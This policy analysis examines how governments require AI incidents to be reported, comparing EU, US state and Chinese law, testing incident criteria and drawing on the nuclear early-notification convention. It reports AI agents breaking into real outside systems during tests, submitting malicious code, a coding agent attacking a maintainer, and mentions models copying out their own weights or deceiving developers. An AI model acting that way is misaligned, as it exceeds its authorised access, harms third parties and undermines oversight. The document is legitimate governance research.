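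Australia currently lets AI companies decide whether to report such incidents, but it plans to require reports within a fixed time and give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

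### Wikis, outside companies and a government test

OpenAI's record on voluntary disclosure is mixed. A swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is a narrower claim than denying that executives had. It also said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment (unintended behaviour by AI), according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. There is no clear standard, but OpenAI did not need one to notify the site's owner.

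Other developers disclosed incidents after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The publicity around OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other companies to search their records, or to reveal what they had already found.

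In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the testing, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. Because the government was operating the agent, it did not have to wait for a company to tell it about the incident. If the project had belonged to a rival state, Britain could have sent a warning sooner than the United States could in the OpenAI cases. But it would also have had to explain why a government agency was running the agent, and it could not have attributed the incident to a private company's mistake.

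There appears to be no public record of one government notifying another in any of these cases, though some may have done so privately. The contacts on record were between companies, from companies to agencies, or from employees to the press.

### If the portal had been Chinese

In this thought experiment, OpenAI's agent enters a Chinese government health portal instead of the Australian one, and everyone then acts on the same timetable. The table uses Beijing time.

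| Time | Event | What US officials would have known | What they could have said that Beijing could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 2–3 am | The agent enters the portal | Nothing | Nothing |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach | Nothing, unless OpenAI told them | If told: the time of entry, the names of files, and a small test file that the agent created |
| 10 September, 12.42 am | OpenAI emails the portal's public inbox | The contents of the email, if OpenAI shared it | The same details, provided the portal had kept its logs for 12 weeks |
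| 11 September, 12.12 pm | Staff find the email | Probably not that anyone had read it | The same details |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | Whatever OpenAI had passed on | The portal's weakness, which Chinese analysts had now confirmed themselves |
| 19 September | The news reaches China's leaders | That Beijing knew, if Chinese officials raised it | The same details, with an offer of OpenAI's records |

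The timing would have been awkward, because OpenAI's email would have arrived two days after the American accusations of distillation, and China's leaders would have heard about the break-in on the day the New York talks began. American officials who already knew would have been wrong to keep quiet until Xi's state visit was over, though they would have been tempted to. The eventual discovery that they had withheld the news would have done more damage than the break-in.

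If they had told Beijing at once, the file names and the test file would have shown that the message came from someone with access to the intruder's records, but not that the intrusion was an accident, since a spy would have the same records. Chinese analysts could have checked the claim that no patient data was taken against whatever logs they had. The crucial claim, that a private company was running the agent and nobody had told it to break in, would have rested on instructions and logs held by OpenAI. Beijing could have asked for copies but could not have been sure that they were unedited.

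The Hugging Face case would have been the best supporting evidence. By September, OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents broke into an American company during a test, and had published a 37-page report about it. An intelligence agency would have had little reason to stage such an embarrassment in advance.

If the Chinese portal instead detects the agent within an hour or two, with all else unchanged, Beijing calls Washington at 4 am on 19 June (4 pm on 18 June in Washington). The American official who answers knows nothing about the agent, and neither do OpenAI's managers. Over the next day, the intelligence agencies check their own operations, and the AI companies reply that they are not aware of anything. If Washington then told Beijing that the agent was not American, it would be speaking honestly, but OpenAI's own review would contradict the statement by 12 August.

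A better answer would be that Washington did not know yet and needed the times and network addresses that Beijing had recorded. With those, OpenAI could search a few minutes of activity instead of billions of runs, and might find the matching activity as quickly as it did with Hugging Face. But sharing them would reveal some of what Beijing's monitoring can see, so Beijing might well refuse. In June the Hugging Face intrusion had also not yet happened, so even a correct explanation, that a test agent looking for health statistics had broken into a government server without being told to, would have sounded like a poor excuse.

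## How national laws define a reportable AI incident

Domestic law decides whether a company must tell its own government about an AI incident, and the main laws disagree about which events count, how soon a company has to report them and to whom. These were the main rules in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
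| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer of the model | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The same |
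| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large AI developers | The state government | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Operators of the affected networks | Regulators and police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

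### The European Union

The AI Act imposes two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, border control and running critical infrastructure. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

Both duties rely on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

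- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If an AI agent copied some passwords from a hospital and did nothing else, the incident would probably be reportable only if the copying infringed someone's fundamental rights, such as the right to data protection. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticized this.

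The deadlines for high-risk systems start when the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Under the text as amended in July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a company can also file an incomplete first report before it understands the cause, then follow it with a full one. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately. Since the amendment, companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model generally report straight to the AI Office, under a new paragraph on the Commission's *Article 75* page.

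However, few companies are likely to file these reports soon. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Schwab and colleagues consider the reporting duty to be in force, but it will probably have little effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect.

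The duty for general-purpose models already applies. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty with no fixed period is hard to enforce because it is unclear when a company has broken it. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

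The Code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, including when a model copies out its own weights. Article 3(49) alone might not cover such a theft until the stolen model had harmed someone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused. According to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026), the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

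Two of the Act's exclusions matter for incidents between states. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not cover research, testing and development before a product is released, except testing in real-world conditions. Developers were testing or training many of the agents that entered outside systems in 2026. If an unreleased model accidentally escapes a closed test, the company could argue that the escape was part of its research, and the AI Office could reply that the test had become a real-world one.

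### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside it. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to harm such as death or injury
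- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

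Gomez and colleagues observe that only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. The Australian Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified, because there is no evidence that it injured anyone or that the agent deceived OpenAI. An American company may therefore have to report an incident to Brussels that it need not report to any American authority.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. It covered stolen model weights and a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour if the event gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and Zhang and colleagues describe the final text as nearly identical to California's, so the broader definition seems to have been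 dropped.

Neither state has any role in the channel with China. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass an incident report to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. The White House task force's October 2026 instruction to disclose incidents immediately could solve this problem, but it does not appear to define an incident, set a deadline in hours or specify a penalty. H.R. 9333 would supply definitions if it became law. Zhang and colleagues think the state laws will generally remain valid unless Congress overrides them.

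### China

China has no single law on AI incidents. The reporting duty most likely to apply comes from the Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, general cybersecurity rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or its data and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a software fault or a natural disaster, so an operator does not have to establish intent before reporting.

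The measures sort incidents into four levels of severity and require reports on the top three. The lowest reportable level, "relatively major", includes incidents that expose the personal data of more than a million people or cause direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure must report any reportable incident to their regulator and the police within one hour. For the two highest levels, the regulator then has another half hour to inform the national authorities. Operators that took reasonable precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none, while those that conceal an incident with serious consequences face a heavier one.

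These deadlines are far shorter than the American and European ones, but they bind the operator of the affected network. If an American company's AI agent did enough damage in a Chinese hospital, the hospital would have to report it within hours. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital, the company might have no duty to report, since its own network and data were unharmed. SB 53 puts the duty on the developer, but usually only after someone has been hurt. Either government could therefore remain unaware of a harmless intrusion by one of its companies' agents, even though it would need to explain such an accident to the other government.

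China has recently made AI more prominent in its emergency planning but has not set a clear threshold for reporting incidents. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised fines for serious security failures and added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services, with ten incident categories and four severity levels. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, but it is only guidance.

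The AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Neither measure required any damage to have occurred. China therefore already has a system for warning users about risky products, even though a developer may not have to report a near miss.

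### Safety, security and *anquan*

A shared legal definition would also have to keep its meaning in translation. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents and "security" protection from attacks, so a translator has to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues call one TC260 document the "AI Safety Governance Framework" and another the "Emergency Response Guidelines for Security of Generative AI Services", although both Chinese titles contain *anquan*.

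The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". If a Chinese duty officer calls Washington about an AI *anquan* incident and the interpreter says "safety incident", the American official will probably think of an accident. If the interpreter says "security incident", the official may think of an attack. The duty officer may not know which it was, so the message should state the suspected cause separately, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer.

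*Anquan* can also cover events that an American official wouldn't expect to hear about. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and conventional security problems. To pass a security assessment, the developer of a public chatbot has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values". If a chatbot produced banned political material, a Chinese regulator could regard that as an AI *anquan* incident. The US government would regard most such material as protected speech, and a request to help suppress it could discredit the reporting channel.

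Experts in unofficial talks have tried to narrow these differences. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have been working on a glossary of AI terms as part of their long-running dialogue, and published interim findings in 2024. A glossary can show officials where a familiar word means something different to the other side, but it does not set the threshold for reporting an incident.

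The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such an incident, such as a near miss, is classed separately as an "AI hazard". In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, which governments can adapt to their own laws.

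China isn't an OECD member, but the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, uses a definition of an AI incident that closely resembles the OECD's. The conference's experts also recommend drawing on the OECD's framework to connect national reporting systems. The American and Chinese governments might therefore agree fairly easily on a description of an AI incident. They would still need a threshold for reporting, because the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident covers harm of any size.

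### Four events under the same rules

This table compares how the laws treat particular events for a large developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and whose model is above the computing thresholds. The judgements are approximate because courts and regulators have not yet settled most of these questions.

| Event | European Union | California and New York | China | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
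| A test agent enters a hospital network, copies passwords and does no lasting damage | Probably reportable within 5 days, if the breach counts as serious | No, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk | A Chinese hospital reports if the event is "relatively major"; the developer probably does not | Incident if the copying violated rights; otherwise a hazard |
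| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not used them | Yes, within 5 days | Not until the theft causes harm such as injury | Yes, if the loss is large enough or seriously threatens national security | Hazard, or an incident if the theft counts as harm to property |
| A model in a laboratory tries to copy itself out, and a safeguard stops it | No incident report, but the company may have to update its safety documents | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | Hazard |
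| A military AI system mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, and people die | No, because the Act excludes military systems | Almost certainly not | No, because the military has its own rules | Incident |

The laws differ most over stolen model weights. The AI Office in Brussels should receive a report of the theft within a week. California's authorities may not be told until someone has used the model to hurt people, when a warning is much less useful. In China, whether the theft must be reported depends partly on the value officials assign to the weights.

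A near miss in the laboratory rarely leads to a report under any of these laws. Under the EU's Code, as Schwab and colleagues explain, the developer first judges whether the event seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If it does, the developer informs the AI Office by updating its safety documents, not by filing an incident report. The decision therefore rests with the developer, which has the most to lose from disclosure.

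The civilian laws all leave out military failures. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and China's Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission. These exclusions do little harm at home, because a government doesn't need a reporting law to learn about its own armed forces' accidents. They would do more harm in an agreement between the United States and China, because negotiators who borrowed their definition from civilian law could easily leave out the accidents most likely to look like an attack.

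Rival states would find it easier to agree on the worst events. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe as one with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and find this consistent with both SB 53 and the top level of China's disaster relief plan. A common threshold could start at that level, but it would have covered none of the known agent intrusions of 2026.

### Trying a set of criteria on real incidents

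Gomez and colleagues tested whether a more careful definition would do better. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from reporting rules in health, finance, aviation and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing law exclude the field, as many do for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
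4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The flowchart sorts incidents into three categories: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support; and "discard". The criteria leave out intent because responders rarely know it early on. This approach comes partly from the international health rules, which apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. It suits a channel between rivals because the first caller may not know whether an attack has taken place.

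The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and escalated five. The five were a cyber-espionage campaign by Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's Claude, a large number of non-consensual sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian-funded influence campaign, and Russian propaganda planted in AI training data.

Two incidents produced an alert. In one, security researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

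The team discarded three cases, including the alleged ricin plot mentioned earlier. In another, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI was not among the causes. The third concerned AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose targets. The framework follows the exclusions in existing laws, though it has no military exclusion of its own, so the team excluded this case at the second step, before considering how much harm had occurred.

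These results suit a public authority better than a pair of rivals. A government will not notify its rival about its own espionage or influence campaigns, which account for at least three of the five escalations. It might report the loss of one of its companies' model weights, which the criteria would escalate immediately. The coding agent case produced only an alert, although the team classed it under loss of control and loss of developer control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it may have been impossible to tell whether anyone had lost control of it.

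Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current laws, including that most require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see the danger but not its consequences. A company may know that its model weights have leaked without ever learning who used them. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage. Stolen weights fit these conditions well.

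Laws also tend to treat each incident separately. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and any one of them might have seemed too minor to escalate. One faulty agent could likewise make dozens of small intrusions into a rival state's hospitals. EU financial rules address this by requiring firms to count computer failures that share a cause as one incident.

Third, some legal tests are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether an event infringed a fundamental right or seriously harmed someone's health. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but leave out a great deal of harm. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's financial rules, which use smaller measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

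The laws also assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. Psychological harm from chatbots has neither, so a rule based on events may miss it entirely. One proposal is to monitor for unusual increases in such harm. Monitoring could improve domestic regulation but matters less for an emergency channel between governments.

The same people designed the criteria, chose the test incidents and applied the criteria to them. They had no independent list of correct answers, so the results show how the criteria behave but not how often they are right. The results also depended heavily on judgement. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm met the scale's numerical descriptions for level 4 in any single category of harm. The team escalated both after judging the combined harm to be more serious, but a government that wanted to stay silent could have stopped at level 3. Gomez and colleagues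 recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Their review of the law also stops in April 2026, before the summer's agent intrusions.

### Reporting rules in other countries

An August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues found that governments rarely require AI incident reports at all. It covers twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, and excludes the United States and China. The survey and the ten-incident test both came from researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, and two people worked on both papers. The survey's agreement with the test is therefore not independent confirmation.

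Across the 20 jurisdictions studied, 27 provisions require or recommend some form of incident reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of these, France and Germany. Only three provisions combine a fixed deadline with a consequence. Two are in the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which the EU has largely postponed, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.

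Indian guidelines deliberately omit penalties, proposing a national AI incident database to which people can report without fear of punishment. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately done the same. South Korea's guidance for financial companies calls for a report as soon as a serious incident might occur, so it covers near misses better than the EU's Code does. But it is voluntary, sets no fixed deadline and applies to only one industry. None of the twenty has a binding duty to report near misses.

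The World Internet Conference's assessment of November 2026 includes the United States and China. Most of its writing group came from Renmin University and other Chinese institutions. One of the project's two leaders was a Cambridge researcher, and contributors came from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. The assessment found stable arrangements for incident reporting in 6 of 24 countries and for cross-border notification in 7.

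The study counted a country's reporting system as stable only if it had an official channel, a legal duty to report and public evidence that officials had handled a real AI incident. It did not count general cybersecurity rules, so China got no credit for its one-hour reporting deadline. It counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, and excluded military AI entirely.

The cross-border figure is harder to interpret. The researchers looked for membership of international cyber emergency networks, agreements to share information about AI, joint safety notices and multinational exercises. A country could have most of these with its allies and still have no arrangement for warning a rival.

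## Nuclear accidents: the 1986 notification convention

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, measured unexplained radioactivity that looked like a leak from their own plant. After about an hour, managers sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to Kyiv Post.

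High readings then appeared elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland, and weather analysis showed that the wind had come from the east. In Uppsala, staff of the Swedish geological survey took a spectrometer onto their roof and found that the radiation was not natural, as two of them recall in SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. The Swedish embassy in Moscow told Soviet officials that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. The officials denied it, and denied it again that afternoon. According to Kyiv Post, Persson, the Swede behind the warning, had not told his superiors what he was doing and feared causing a political crisis by mistake.

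Time reported that the denials went on for six hours. At 9 pm, Moscow television broadcast a four-sentence government statement admitting that an accident had damaged one of Chernobyl's reactors. The government did not mention when this had happened or whether any radioactivity had escaped, which neighbouring countries most needed to know.

Sweden was well equipped to press the point because its defence research institute already ran a network of air-sampling stations and a laboratory that could identify the material they collected. An article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, describes both as essential to the early mapping of the fallout.

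### From voluntary advice to a treaty

Governments had discussed a treaty on nuclear emergencies for two decades before the 1986 convention. A draft agreement on emergency assistance failed in the 1960s (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to prepare a convention, but the agency's members decided to start with non-binding advice.

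That advice included the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which encouraged neighbouring countries to agree to notify each other about any release that might cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance". Soviet experts were in the group that drafted the guidelines, but their government kept quiet about Chernobyl fifteen months after the IAEA printed them.

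The accident removed most of the resistance to a binding treaty. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and finished two drafts by 15 August, one on notification and one on assistance. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. Flakus and Johnson (1998) remark on this speed in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*. The convention took effect on 27 October and has 136 parties, including a few international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

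### What a government must report

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) limits the convention to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that have caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It sets no numerical threshold for dose, quantity or distance. The convention does not cover a near miss that was never likely to release anything, or a serious leak that will clearly stay within the country.

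The article is more precise about where the accident has to happen. It lists reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes for uses such as medicine and industry, and radioisotope power sources in space objects. In a 1989 commentary reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the lawyer Berthold Moser explains that the article applies whether the owner is a government or a company, and whether the purpose is civil or military. Responsibility lies with the state that has jurisdiction or control. The article's scope is broader than that of the AI laws in Europe, California and China, which leave out military systems.

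Under Article 2, the government must notify "forthwith" the countries that the accident may affect, and the IAEA. The convention does not put this in hours. The first message needs only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Further information has to follow "promptly", and Article 5 sets out what it should contain:

- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
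- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the plant, taken or planned
- how the release will probably behave over time.

The notifying government has to send only the information it has, then add to it as it learns more, so not knowing the cause doesn't excuse a late warning. A channel for AI incidents could use almost the same rules, with network addresses and known weaknesses reported in place of weather data.

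Article 7 requires each country to name a contact point that is available at all times. A recipient may use the information without restriction unless the sender gives it in confidence. Argentina's expert complained that this clause had originally been a promise to use the information to protect people's health and not for political or commercial ends. Such a promise might matter more between the United States and China than it did in 1986, since each would worry that the other would quote its warning when announcing sanctions.

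The convention provides no inspections and no penalties. If two governments disagree about whether one of them should have reported, Article 11 requires them to consult. After a year, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any country can opt out of both when it joins, as China and the United States did.

### Why the threshold has no number

Several delegations criticized the phrase "radiological safety significance" on the day they accepted it. Their statements are in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The Swiss expert pointed out that European countries had just interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and would probably do the same with this phrase. Experts from Luxembourg, Portugal and Canada also found the threshold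 too vague. The Dutch expert observed that the country where the accident happened would judge whether a release was significant and whether it was likely to reach another country.

Switzerland and the Netherlands proposed triggers that did not depend on a numerical threshold. Switzerland wanted a government to notify others whenever it took measures to protect its own population from radiation. The Dutch trigger was an extensive emergency response outside the plant. Either would have been easy to apply, because a government knows when it has ordered an evacuation, and outsiders can often see one. Italy wanted governments to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Some delegations replied that the IAEA's board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with possible cross-border effects. Italy refused to join the consensus on scope that day.

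The record gives no single reason for leaving the threshold open. The experts had four weeks, no agreed way of applying the international radiation limits, and a bigger argument about nuclear weapons to settle. Sweden's expert expected neighbouring states to write "well-defined trigger levels" into their own agreements, and the chairman left proposals on thresholds for possible further study. Cameron (1988) sees in the conventions a determination to keep national control over nuclear matters, and the vague wording helped states do that. Australia tried to reduce the harm from this vagueness by putting on record its interpretation that a government should notify when in doubt.

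Disagreement over nuclear weapons nearly prevented the convention's adoption. Many delegations wanted it to cover every nuclear accident. The American expert said that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose including weapons, even implicitly. India's expert responded to the claim that weapons accidents were very unlikely by saying that the nuclear powers would then have almost nothing to report. The compromise was Article 3, under which countries "may" notify each other of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China indicated that they would do so voluntarily. France had favoured full coverage but considered that any government could withhold information to protect its national security. The United States and the Soviet Union also had a separate agreement on weapons accidents.

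### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan reported the emergency to the IAEA the same day and kept sending updates. A month later it rated the accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, and estimated the radioactive release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's.

Japan could hardly have hidden the accident, because television had shown the explosions and monitoring stations across the northern hemisphere detected the fallout within weeks. Fukushima therefore shows that the convention's procedures can work in a real emergency, but it provides little evidence about whether the duty to notify changed what Japan did.

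The convention's vagueness still caused some trouble. On 4 April, the plant's operator began releasing roughly 10,000 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea protested that Japan had not properly warned it. Under the convention, it was initially up to Japan to judge whether the water "could be of radiological safety significance" to South Korea.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

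In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that nuclear reactors produce, in their air filters. *What caused a plume of radioactive ruthenium in Europe in 2017?* (Howes, 2019) describes how an informal network connected the laboratories. The IAEA's emergency centre then formally asked the European monitoring networks for their measurements. These ranged from 0.0008 to 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The highest readings were about 100 times what Europe had recorded after Fukushima, but still harmless.

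No government acknowledged being the source of the cloud. *A Radioactive Cloud Wafts Over Europe* (Cowell, 2017) reported that on 9 November France's radiation protection institute placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Inverse reported that in December Russian officials again denied that Mayak was the source and suggested that the cloud came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere.

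Mountain stations had recorded less ruthenium than stations lower down, which did not fit a satellite, because a satellite would have left the most ruthenium high in the atmosphere (Inverse, *Origin of Mysterious Radioactive Cloud Over Europe Finally Traced to Source*). In July 2019, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues combined results from 176 stations in 29 countries in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* and concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. Nuclear Engineering International noted at the time that no Russian nuclear facility had reported an incident.

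A military origin remained possible for another year. In June 2020, Hopp, Zok and colleagues compared stable ruthenium isotopes in air filters from before, during and after the release and found the isotopes consistent with civilian activity (*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*).

Outsiders therefore knew within days that something had happened, and within about six weeks they knew roughly where. They needed 22 months to make a strong case that a particular plant was the source, and 32 months to settle whether the source was civil or military. A government deciding whether to retaliate for an apparent attack would not have that long.

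Russia's silence may not have broken the convention. If the accident was unlikely to cause dangerous radiation levels abroad, Russia could have argued that it fell below the threshold in Article 1. Instead, Russia denied that there had been an accident.

### The Nyonoksa explosion, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa in northern Russia killed at least five people. According to the Russian weather service, radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to as much as 16 times its normal level. Outside specialists concluded that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had failed.

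Two days later, the radiation monitoring stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. The organization's head published a simulation in which the plume reached Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo at about the time each station stopped sending data. Bilibino was outside the simulated area, so an ordinary fault is more plausible there.

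All these stations were on Russian territory. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that the Defence Ministry, which had carried out the missile test, also operated them. A specialist at the James Martin Center in California told DW that the stations probably kept recording while their data was withheld. Russia maintained that it had no obligation to share the data, according to South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline*. RFE/RL reported that two Russian stations were transmitting again by 20 August.

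Russian officials had publicly acknowledged both the explosion and the radioactive cloud, so they were not hiding the accident itself. Daryl Kimball, an American arms control specialist quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), thought Russia was trying to obscure how the missile's propulsion worked, which the isotopes in a plume can reveal. The University of Vienna's running record of the case (2019) mentions fission isotopes that indicated a reactor accident.

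That finding also affects whether the convention applied. The convention covers a reactor wherever it is, but it covers a radioisotope battery, the other device that specialists considered, only in space objects and some civilian uses. Russia could also have called the event a weapons accident, which it was free not to report under Article 3. And the plume may have been too weak to matter abroad. There appears to be no public record of a notification under the convention, but it would be hard to prove that Russia owed one.

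### Does the convention work?

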